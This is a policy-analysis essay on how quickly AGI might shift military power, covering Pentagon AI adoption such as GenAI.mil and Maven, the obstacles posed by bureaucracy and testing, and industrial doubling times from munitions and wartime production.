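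Mueller notes that instead of attacking, China's leaders might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. Fearon also thinks a calculated first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. Better tracking of nuclear weapons would make that fear worse. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, nuclear powers that expect to lose their weapons in a surprise attack have to take ambiguous warnings seriously and keep their forces closer to launch.

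The leading country could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Such a promise is hard to believe because the United States would make it before gaining overwhelming power and would have much less reason to keep it afterward. But a rival that already doubts whether AI could disarm it may need only a little reassurance to hold back.

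The rival's choices also matter. Extra decoys and patrols would let its leaders wait to find out whether an attack was real. A policy of launching on warning would force them to decide within minutes, even though the warning might be false.

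## How fast the Pentagon has taken up frontier AI, and whether AGI could bypass its bureaucracy

The US military can now give new AI tools to a large part of its workforce within months, but changing how it fights takes much longer. For example, the software that helped the military choose targets in Iran in 2026 grew out of a project that began in 2017.

People who expect an abrupt shift answer that AGI could itself do much of the work of adoption. This is plausible for paperwork, software integration and training. AGI seems less likely to shorten delays caused by waiting for Congress or a commander to decide something, though a government in a crisis could remove many of those delays without AI.

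### The chatbot rollout

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026, for sensitive but unclassified work. Staff can use ChatGPT for tasks such as filling out travel forms.

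The number of AI users at the Pentagon grew from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million in June (DefenseScoop, 2026) and 1.7 million at the end of August (Fortune, 2026), out of a workforce of about 3 million. But the 1.7 million includes anyone who has ever used the site, so regular use is a better measure. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that about half a million people seem to use generative AI almost every day. That is about one in six of the workforce.

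The official figures are also hard to reconcile. The week Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the weekly number was larger than Mazol's total. Mazol may have been repeating the August figure.

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that he wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026, the administration's new name for the Defense Department). A new board would meet monthly to waive rules that got in the way, and staff were to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment."

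ChatGPT took far longer than 30 days to reach Pentagon staff. OpenAI announced the service on February 9 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), almost seven months before staff could use it. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. The delay does not prove that the Pentagon missed Hegseth's target, because approving a new supplier takes more work than updating a model from an approved one. But in June, President Trump gave officials 120 days to revise their procurement to close the gap between the models available to the public and to national security staff, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The gap evidently still existed five months after Hegseth's order.

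### AI in the war with Iran

The strongest evidence of military use comes from Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one display and speeds up the selection of targets. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

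In May, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that coordinating targets in the region now took hours instead of weeks. Stanley's office runs the program, so it has an interest in reporting success. The number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles the United States had, and on Iran's air defenses. Still, even if the true improvement is somewhat smaller, it would be a real change in how a headquarters works.

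Maven spread during the war. Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. In testimony, Stanley claimed a fourfold increase in users but put the total in May at just over 50,000, which does not fit Mazol's figures well. In October, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marines had widened access across their service.

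The war also showed that Maven had not yet improved some tasks. Stanley said the Pentagon was good at using data for tactical tasks but not at connecting it to supply chains and purchasing, which it would need to do in a war of three to six months. Finding targets faster adds to that need because it also uses up missiles faster.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had planned to offer Anthropic's model, Claude, on GenAI.mil as well, but the two sides could not agree on terms. Vincent recounts that Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the Pentagon from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use whatever it bought for any purpose it considered lawful. In his January memorandum, Hegseth had already told officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days.

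About six months before ChatGPT arrived, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from all national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled that the designation and the actions against the company were illegal.

The dispute also shows how long it takes to replace a model once people depend on it. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, more than half a year after the order to remove them.

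A company would probably build the first AGI, and it might disagree with the government about how to use it. Abrupt-shift scenarios often leave this out and treat "the United States" as a single actor that would own the AGI. In the June memorandum, the president told agencies to make sure no company could switch off or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. A government could try to force a company to cooperate, but a court case or a walkout by engineers could use up much of a few months' lead.

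### What has changed and what has not

A military gains something when individuals use chatbots at their desks, more when whole units change how they work, and still more when it changes its doctrine (its official guidance on how to fight) and its force structure (its mix of units, people and equipment).

Targeting has changed the most. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley said that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets marked. Stanley added that the most successful organizations had changed how they operate instead of automating what they already did. Most GenAI.mil users are probably still automating what they already did, like the lawyers in Danzig's example who saw the personal computer as a better typewriter.

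Training has lagged behind access. By May, GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users, and the Pentagon had trained more than 30,000 people to use it, or about one for every forty users. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes a week of lessons for instructors in February 2026 and plans for a standard eight-hour course. The official in charge of the training plan said Maven was reaching units so fast that training had to speed up to keep pace.

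There is much less evidence that force structure has changed. Stanley's testimony describes experiments with drone swarms, but no existing brigade, squadron or fleet reorganized around AI. In his memorandum, Hegseth had asked staff to rebuild each routine the way they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just add AI to it. Nine or ten months is too short to judge whether they will.

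In November the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) traces the change to a September 29 executive order that directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence." The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, and the office's programs continue as before. The new name is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon has superintelligence or expects it soon. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate.

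### Why some innovations spread slowly

Horowitz offered an explanation for this kind of pattern, called adoption-capacity theory, in the 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. The theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. Cheap innovations that fit existing routines spread quickly. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to fight in a new way, so few states mastered them. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, but many older militant groups with settled methods never took it up.

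The theory fits the Pentagon's record well. Private investors had already paid to develop the chatbots, and an officer can use one without asking anyone else to change. Redesigning a headquarters around AI, however, means abolishing some jobs and moving authority between offices, and the people affected may resist.

However, slow adoption does not always mean a gradual shift in power. Horowitz argued that when an innovation is hard to adopt, the few states that succeed keep their advantage for longer. If AGI were both very powerful and very hard to adopt, the first military to reorganize around it might stay ahead for years. Gradualists would then have underestimated the leader's advantage over other militaries, even if they were right about the average military.

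Audits support the theory's emphasis on organization. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce. Those findings predate Hegseth's strategy, so they are better evidence of where the Pentagon started than of how fast it is moving now. But the practitioners IST surveyed in 2026 still named the workforce, data and procurement as obstacles.

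Some AI researchers agree that institutions will determine the pace of change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. They criticize "technological determinism," the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle.

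They are just as critical of people who name an obstacle and stop there. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They would also ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe. The same question applies to the Pentagon's delays. A delay that protects soldiers from faulty software will be harder to remove than one caused only by outdated paperwork.

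### Chinese military writers on the same problem

American delays would matter less if China's armed forces faced similar ones. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals and newspapers linked to the Chinese military. Many of the articles are about integration, and their writers want AI to connect every step of the "kill chain," from finding a target to striking it, and to combine information from land, sea, air and space. They also want it to speed up the delivery of supplies.

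Chinese writers worry that they have too little data, that their algorithms are inadequate and that commanders do not understand AI well enough. China has not fought a major war since 1979, while Hegseth's memorandum lists two decades of American operational data as a U.S. advantage. The Chinese writers also fear that AI will give an enemy new ways to attack or deceive them.

This is moderate evidence for the gradualist view, because it suggests that both militaries expect to spend years connecting AI to everything else. It is only moderate because academic articles may not reflect what units do, as Wang and colleagues caution. The writers they reviewed also paid little attention to the possibility that AI might act outside human control, so they were probably thinking of AI mainly as a tool. Xi Jinping has made the integration of AI a priority, and a leader with few legal constraints might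 remove some obstacles by decree, but not a lack of combat data.

### How AGI might get around the delays

The argument that AGI could bypass the Pentagon's bureaucracy starts from the fact that people currently do the work of adopting AI. They write security documents, connect databases, test code, draft contracts and teach courses. By definition, AGI could do nearly all of this as well as a skilled employee, and the Pentagon could run as many copies as its computers allowed.

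Software approval is a good test of whether AGI could bypass the Pentagon's bureaucracy. Before a program can run on a military network, an official has to grant an "authority to operate," which means accepting the program's risk. Stanley called this step a bottleneck and said that getting from the first public request for proposals to that approval could take 18 months. The Pentagon is already trying out AI to speed up approvals and draft contracts. Stanley said about 90 percent of the language in those contracts is standard.

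Suppose 12 of the 18 months go to preparing and checking documents, four to tests and two to waiting for an official's decision. If AI did the documents ten times faster, the process would take a little over seven months. To get it down to weeks, the Pentagon would also have to shorten the tests and the wait. The wait might even grow, because faster paperwork would send more applications to the same official. An office could solve that by letting AI approve routine cases, but it would give up some human control.

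AI workers would probably do better at tasks with a clear test of success, such as making two databases exchange records, than at open-ended ones, such as redesigning a headquarters. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's abilities on these two kinds of task, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents. AGI that matched skilled people at nearly everything would have closed most of that gap, so their evidence is more relevant to when such AI will arrive than to what it could do afterward.

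A government could also leave most of the bureaucracy unchanged and give its best AI to a small team. Project Maven began this way. A deputy secretary of defense set it up with six people in April 2017, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. By December its algorithms were analyzing drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. But the project took almost nine years to grow into a system that could support a war on the scale of the one with Iran. A small secret team with AGI might mount a major cyber operation or design a weapon within months, but it could not retrain a fleet without the participation of the people who serve in it.

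In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) proposes that the Pentagon station liaisons inside AI companies. When the liaisons saw a breakthrough coming, the company would delay the model's public release so that the military could use it first. Elbaum does not think early access is enough, however, because the armed forces would still have to integrate, test and deploy the model.

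A crisis is the third way around the rules. The war with Iran doubled the number of Maven users, by Mazol's count, and Stanley said his office took less than 24 hours to meet requests for commercial data from the command running the war. Beall wants similar urgency before any war begins, so that years of work take months and months of work take days. Beall also wants the government to have plans ready to nationalize AI development, or to start a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, in case AGI threatens the constitutional order. Aschenbrenner goes further in *Situational Awareness* and expects the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

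Governments do suspend rules in emergencies, so this part of the argument is strong. But leaders have to recognize the emergency in time, and many of IST's respondents doubted that AGI would come with reliable warning signs.

### Which delays AGI could shorten

AGI could do little about budget law, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. Hegseth's board can waive only rules that Congress did not write, and the June presidential memorandum can be carried out only as far as Congress funds it. In September the Pentagon was still asking Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program of secure data centers. AI could prepare the request and answer legislators' questions overnight, but Congress would still have to approve the money.

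Officials have ways to work within the law, though. Stanley's office, by its own account, cut the time for awarding some contracts from years to as little as 45 days by using agreements that are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. That saving came mainly from a different legal procedure and didn't require AGI. In March, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent program, which was meant to give it "stable funding," according to the order quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Congress can also act quickly if it is frightened. It approved $40 billion in emergency spending three days after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

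AGI could speed up some parts of testing but not others. It could write test plans, search code for flaws and run thousands of simulated battles in a day, but simulations can leave out the conditions that make a system fail. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Armed forces would want to try a new system in mud, under jamming and with tired soldiers, and AGI could not make those field exercises go faster.

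The Pentagon can also save time by testing less. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, as cited by the technology website 3DTested, Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. Cuts like this could get AI to soldiers sooner, but with more faults. After a serious accident, the Pentagon might restore the tests it had dropped and lose some of the time it had gained.

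Classified data causes delays because its formats and labels are incompatible and because someone has to decide which people and systems may see it. AGI could probably sort out the formats and labels quickly, since that is mostly programming. Someone would still have to decide who and what gets access, although Hegseth has made refusals harder by requiring offices to justify them within seven days.

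The shortage of computing power is harder to solve. Mazol told the same conference that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center, so it needs secure ones of its own. Stanley testified that new infrastructure has taken three to five years, and that the Pentagon hopes to avoid the wait by using capacity that companies already have. If the first AGI needed enormous computing power, the military might have too few secure machines to run the many copies it would want for speeding up everything else.

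Training is probably the delay that AGI could shorten most. Soldiers would need less instruction to use an AI that understands ordinary speech than to use a complicated program, and the AI could tutor each of them individually. If AI workers did an entire job, nobody would have to learn it. Commanders and their staffs would still need to practice together and rehearse what to do when the system fails.

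Trust depends partly on experience. A commander may want to see how a system behaves in many real operations, but wars are too rare to provide them on demand. AGI could explain its reasoning, but a persuasive explanation can be wrong. Still, people sometimes trust machines quickly. If an AI had been right every day for a year, many officers would probably stop checking it, whether or not they should. 3DTested quotes an official named Whitworth as saying that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, produced without human involvement.

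Command authority is different because it is a decision about who may give which orders. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required it to keep the chain of command. A president could change such a policy in an afternoon, and AGI would not speed that up. But AGI could change the reasons for doing so, for example if leaders believed that an enemy had already let its AI act without waiting for approval.

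## How fast superintelligent designs could become weapons in quantity

A better weapon design changes the balance of power only after factories have made enough copies. Superintelligence could probably speed up production a great deal, but the first weapons it designed would have to be made with existing factories, machine tools and materials. A decisive arsenal therefore seems very unlikely within months of a breakthrough. It is possible within several years if robots can build more factories and more robots.

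The time this would take depends mainly on how quickly such an economy could double in size. Published estimates of the doubling time range from a week to about two years, but no country has ever had an economy of this kind.

### How an industrial explosion would work

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has done much of the work on this idea. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Forethought's researchers think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more factories and robots. In the third, machines assemble products atom by atom, which no factory can do today. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, and how far natural resources would limit that growth.

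They also argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software, because an automated industry could grow just by copying itself, while software improves only when somebody has a new idea.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast that copying could go without new technology. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. By this estimate, a fully automated economy using the same production methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

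Today's economy grows much more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers. A second factory is useless without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. An economy with robot workers could reinvest nearly all its output. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder also discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit such an economy. A power station built to last 50 years is a poor investment if the economy will be a thousand times larger in ten.

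The one-year figure applies to an economy that has already automated. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double the first time, because it has few suitable robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

Binder's tables also average over whole industries. If a missile needs a chemical that only one plant makes, a shortage could stop the missile's production for a year, even if the tables showed no problem in the chemical industry as a whole. The estimate is therefore more reliable for industry as a whole than for a particular weapon.

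*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, turns similar assumptions into a story. The United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where superintelligent AI plans production and governments waive most rules. By the end of that year, the zones are making a million new robots a month. The zones would double in about a year on their own, and trade with the rest of the economy speeds their growth. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this scenario close to the most likely single path, but its authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

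One of their reference points is that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. That comparison leaves out the steel mills, chip plants and power stations that supply the factory. Binder's tables include those suppliers and still give a doubling time of about a year, so the omission may not matter much.

### What different doubling times imply

Ten doublings increase output about a thousandfold (2^10 = 1,024). The table shows how long ten doublings take and how much output grows in two years.

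| Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 10 years | 4 times |
| 6 months | 5 years | 16 times |
| 2 months | 20 months | about 4,000 times |

The last column also shows how many times more a country would produce than an equally large rival if it started two years earlier and grew at the same rate. If output doubles every year, the leader would make four times as much as the rival, as Binder points out. That would help greatly in a long war, but would not by itself eliminate the rival's nuclear weapons. If output doubles every two months, the leader would make thousands of times as much, and the rival could hardly compete in any kind of weapon.

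Growth might also speed up as AI designs better robots and factories. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years instead of ten. The first three take more than half of that time, so the slow start matters even if growth later becomes very fast.

A government would also have to choose between weapons and growth, because a robot that is assembling drones cannot also assemble factory equipment. In *AI 2027*, most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. This approach eventually produces the largest arsenal, but it adds few weapons in the early years, when a frightened rival might attack. Delaney notes that even a dominant United States might avoid confronting China because doing so would divert resources from growth.

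### Artillery shells since 2022

American production of 155-millimeter artillery shells shows how slowly a rich country can expand its output even when it tries. The Army made about 14,000 a month when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026).

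That is roughly one doubling every three years. The plan required one doubling every 15 or 16 months, so even if it had fully succeeded, growth would have been slower than Binder expects from an automated economy.

Army officials misjudged how long the expansion would take. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) put output at 40,000 a month in June 2025, when the Army expected to reach its goal only a few months late. An Army spokesperson quoted in Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026* blamed the delay on "supply chains, raw materials, et cetera." By March 2026, monthly output was slightly lower than in June 2025.

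The largest single failure was a highly automated plant in Mesquite, Texas, which was supposed to supply metal bodies for 30,000 shells a month. It opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made one that met the Army's specifications. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, draws on an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to explain why. The contractor, a division of General Dynamics, had bought machinery for an older type of shell and tried to adapt it to a longer, heavier one. The Army knowingly accepted the risk because new machines would have taken longer to get.

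General Dynamics has since agreed to finish the plant with its own money, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Altman cites Bloomberg as reporting that the company will spend $200 million and replace the equipment.

Expanding one stage of production does little to raise output if another falls behind. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. But without the Mesquite plant, its other three plants can make metal bodies for only 71,000 a month, so the extra packing capacity would go unused.

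The United States may be able to do far more than this record shows. The Army spent $4.5 billion on making these shells between February 2022 and September 2025, as Vandiver (2026) reported in *Stars and Stripes*. That was less than 0.2 percent of Pentagon spending in that period. A government that believed its survival was at stake would spend far more, and would probably buy several kinds of machinery at once in case one failed.

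### Interceptors, submarines and drones

Planned growth in interceptor production is also slow. In January 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin reached a seven-year agreement to raise annual production capacity for the PAC-3 MSE, which the Patriot air-defense system fires at incoming missiles, from about 600 to 2,000, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). The company's chief executive expected to reach the higher rate by the end of 2030, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin announce plans to triple PAC-3 production* (2026) reports. That is again about one doubling every three years.

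Demand could easily exceed even the higher rate. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days of war in 2026. A year's output at the higher rate would not have provided one PAC-3 MSE for each of those missiles, though the defenders also had other interceptors.

Some of the delay comes from a lack of firm orders. In November 2025 a Lockheed Martin executive projected only 750 interceptors a year by 2027, according to Shephard's *Lockheed's deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost*. Two months later, a long-term commitment had raised the target to 2,000 a year. Companies will not build a factory for weapons the government may stop buying, but a determined government can solve that problem without AI by committing to long-term purchases.

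A missile company also depends on its suppliers. The Pentagon made a separate seven-year agreement to triple production of the seekers that guide these interceptors, as The Washington Times (2026) reported in April. Lockheed Martin has agreed to quadruple its production capacity for THAAD, which intercepts missiles at higher altitudes, and for a new ground-launched strike missile. These programs may compete for some of the same parts and workers.

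Submarines take even longer to build. The US Navy has ordered about two Virginia-class attack submarines a year since 2011, but in the years after 2022 American shipyards built only about 1.2 a year. The shipyards lacked experienced welders and pipefitters, and suppliers delivered parts late. Each boat takes well over five years to build, so even a perfect new design would not improve the fleet for the first few years.

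Drones can be produced much faster, because many use commercial parts and need no special factory. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator program to field several thousand autonomous drones and boats within two years, but it had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's use of AI. Outside the military, companies around the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, so American factories could make many more than the Pentagon has bought.

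### Which delays more intelligence could remove

The trouble at Mesquite was partly an error of judgment, and superintelligence would supply better judgment. A good simulation might have predicted that the adapted machines would fail. After the plant opened, an AI that understood metal forging better than any engineer might have found the fault in weeks. The company would still have had to order new machines and wait for them, but it could have ordered them much sooner.

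AI could also relieve the shortage of skilled workers. It might train new welders faster by watching each weld and correcting mistakes immediately, and capable robots could eventually do the welding. The first phase of the industrial explosion depends on this kind of help, and there is no evidence in the shell or submarine record that it would fail.

Machine tools are harder to produce quickly because making them requires other machine tools. AI could run the existing ones around the clock and choose which new ones to build first, but the stock would still have to grow from its present size. Rocket motor production would also have to grow from its present capacity. The number of American companies making solid rocket motors for missiles fell from six in the mid-1990s to two by the late 2010s, and for years they relied on a single domestic producer for the main ingredient in the propellant.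 AI could quickly design another plant to make that ingredient, but building the plant would still take time.

The United States stopped making TNT in 1986. In May 2024 an Army official said that the time needed to start producing explosives and propellants was still a problem (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). Some production steps take a fixed time. For example, workers cast solid rocket propellant as a thick liquid, which then takes days to cure. A superintelligence might find a propellant that cures in an hour, but it would still have to show that missiles containing it could be stored safely for years.

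A rival may control some of the materials needed for weapons. China refines most of the world's rare earths and makes most of the strong magnets used in guided missiles, and in 2025 it tightened export controls on them. Binder argues that minerals will not stop an industrial explosion, since mining is only about 1 percent of output and even much higher costs would barely slow growth. That is reasonable over ten years, but over two years a country without its own refineries could still run out of magnets, unless AI found a substitute or the country had a large stockpile.

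Field trials would delay an entirely new weapon, as they delay new military software. They matter more when the factory is fast, because it might build 100,000 weapons with the same fault before anyone noticed.

Intelligence could remove many of the delays caused by mistakes and lack of skill, but delays caused by too few machines or materials would shrink only as new plants opened, so construction speed is especially important. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China and usually takes two years or more in the West. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months.

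### Factory conversion in the Second World War

People who expect fast growth often cite the American economy in the Second World War, when car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft. Kokotajlo and Lifland model their special economic zones on it. Denain and Rivière collected growth rates for several such cases. The right-hand column below shows their figures as doubling times.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
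|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber | none | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and European shells since 2022 | none | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Human managers with 1940s technology doubled output every five to eight months in the three American wartime cases. Binder's automated economy would double more slowly than that, so a one-year doubling time should not seem far-fetched.

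The wartime figures describe single products, however, and the economy as a whole grew far less. Factories made more tanks because they stopped making cars. Once a country has converted all its suitable factories, it has to build new ones, which can take years. Even with abundant government money and wartime urgency, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Ford began building its bomber plant on an empty site at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941, and the plant did not reach its full rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

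Converting civilian factories would also work better for some modern weapons than others. A car plant already handles motors, batteries and metal frames, so it could probably switch to robots or large drones, but it has little that would help it make missile seekers or submarine reactors. If superintelligence designed effective weapons around parts that car and phone factories already make, it could avoid many of the delays in missile production. This may speed up production more than any other design improvement.

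Denain and Rivière estimated how a similar surge would affect robot production. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if suppliers expanded aggressively. The tightest constraint is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots.

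In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches 12 million a year about a year after superintelligence arrives. Denain and Rivière would consider that rate remarkable even after three years, at least for humanoids. But they deliberately left out superintelligent management and robots that build robots, and the scenario depends on both. They also note that factories already make 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, so the scenario's figure means little without a description of what the robots can do.

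Their estimates for drones are much higher, partly because Ukraine's small workshops have increased drone output so rapidly. They consider 100 to 200 million a year achievable by the end of 2030 and 300 to 500 million physically plausible, with ordinary human engineers in charge. Cheap drones could therefore change military power quickly even if the industrial explosion never happened.

### RAND's four competitions and the value of numbers

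How much production matters depends on whether a country needs many weapons or a few excellent ones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), examines this competition between quantity and quality. The other three it covers are hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense.

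On the first, they expect AI to favor quantity over quality. For decades the United States has bought small numbers of very good, very expensive aircraft. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit or trained pilot, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, a summary of the report, gives the example of a robotic fighter that would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20.

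The argument uses a model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War. If every weapon on each side can fire at every weapon on the other, a force's fighting strength is its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose 300 superb jets meet 950 simple drones, and each jet destroys enemies nine times as fast as a drone does. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 1 × 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. The square root of the difference between the two strengths gives the number of drones left when the last jet is gone, about 304.

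The ratio of nine comes from a comparison of fighters in 1945. Heitzenrater and colleagues credit Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with about a nine-to-one advantage in quality over the propeller-driven American P-51D. Three times as many P-51Ds would have been enough to cancel that advantage. They think nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent.

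The lower price of robotic aircraft strengthens the case for fielding them in large numbers. At 4.7 drones for the price of one jet, the 950 drones cost a third less than the 300 jets they defeat. With equal budgets, the drone force would have 1,410 aircraft and would finish the battle with more than 1,000 left. But if each drone cost more than a third as much as a jet, the jets would win at equal cost. Drones could easily become that expensive if officials kept adding features. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* describes autonomous aircraft as a potentially more affordable alternative to crewed fighters, but also cites an earlier program for low-cost aircraft as a warning.

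Lanchester's model also assumes that all the drones arrive together. If the same 950 drones attacked in three equal waves, the jets would defeat each wave, and about 238 of them would survive. A country therefore needs bases, transport and command systems that can bring its weapons to the same battle at once. Cheap, short-range drones might never reach a war across the Pacific.

Abrupt-shift theorists could accept the model but dispute the nine-to-one limit, which comes from weapons that people designed. If superintelligence made one side's weapons 10,000 times as effective, the other side would need 100 times as many to match them. They could also point out that the leader might have both better weapons and more of them. If numbers doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times as many weapons and 16 times the fighting strength, even if the weapons were identical.

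The weaker side has more hope in the other three competitions. Heitzenrater and colleagues think AI could manage deception as systematically as it manages sensors, by moving decoys, faking radio traffic and timing movements for when no satellite is overhead. Geist, one of the seven authors, had already doubted that any computer could combine the data from all the necessary sensors. Their reason is that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time. But an attacker might need only a good approximation. Deception also depends on production, because a side has to make its decoys.

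They expect command to remain partly central and partly local, because front-line units and their headquarters will still know different things. They think AI could eventually favor the defender in cyber conflict by writing software with fewer flaws, though AI security systems would themselves become targets. Overall, they advise using AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience." Under mission command, senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. They also think the advantage may go to whichever side reorganizes best, as Horowitz and other gradualists would expect.

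### Which country would start with more factories

If numbers matter this much, the first country to build superintelligence might not be in the strongest position. Layton, writing for the US Air Force's Air University, cites the argument that a long war could favor China because American industry could not replace military losses quickly, and the United States would lose its technological edge as those losses mounted. China is also ahead in automation. In 2024 its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots, compared with 32,200 in American factories, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Chinese companies had close to 90 percent of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025.

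Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. This could happen if the country started with more industry and its rival's lead in AGI was too short to make up the difference. For example, if China began with nine times the robot industry of the United States and both grew at the same rate, the United States would need a head start of a little over three doublings to draw level. That is more than three years if industry doubles every year, or a little over six months if it doubles every two months.

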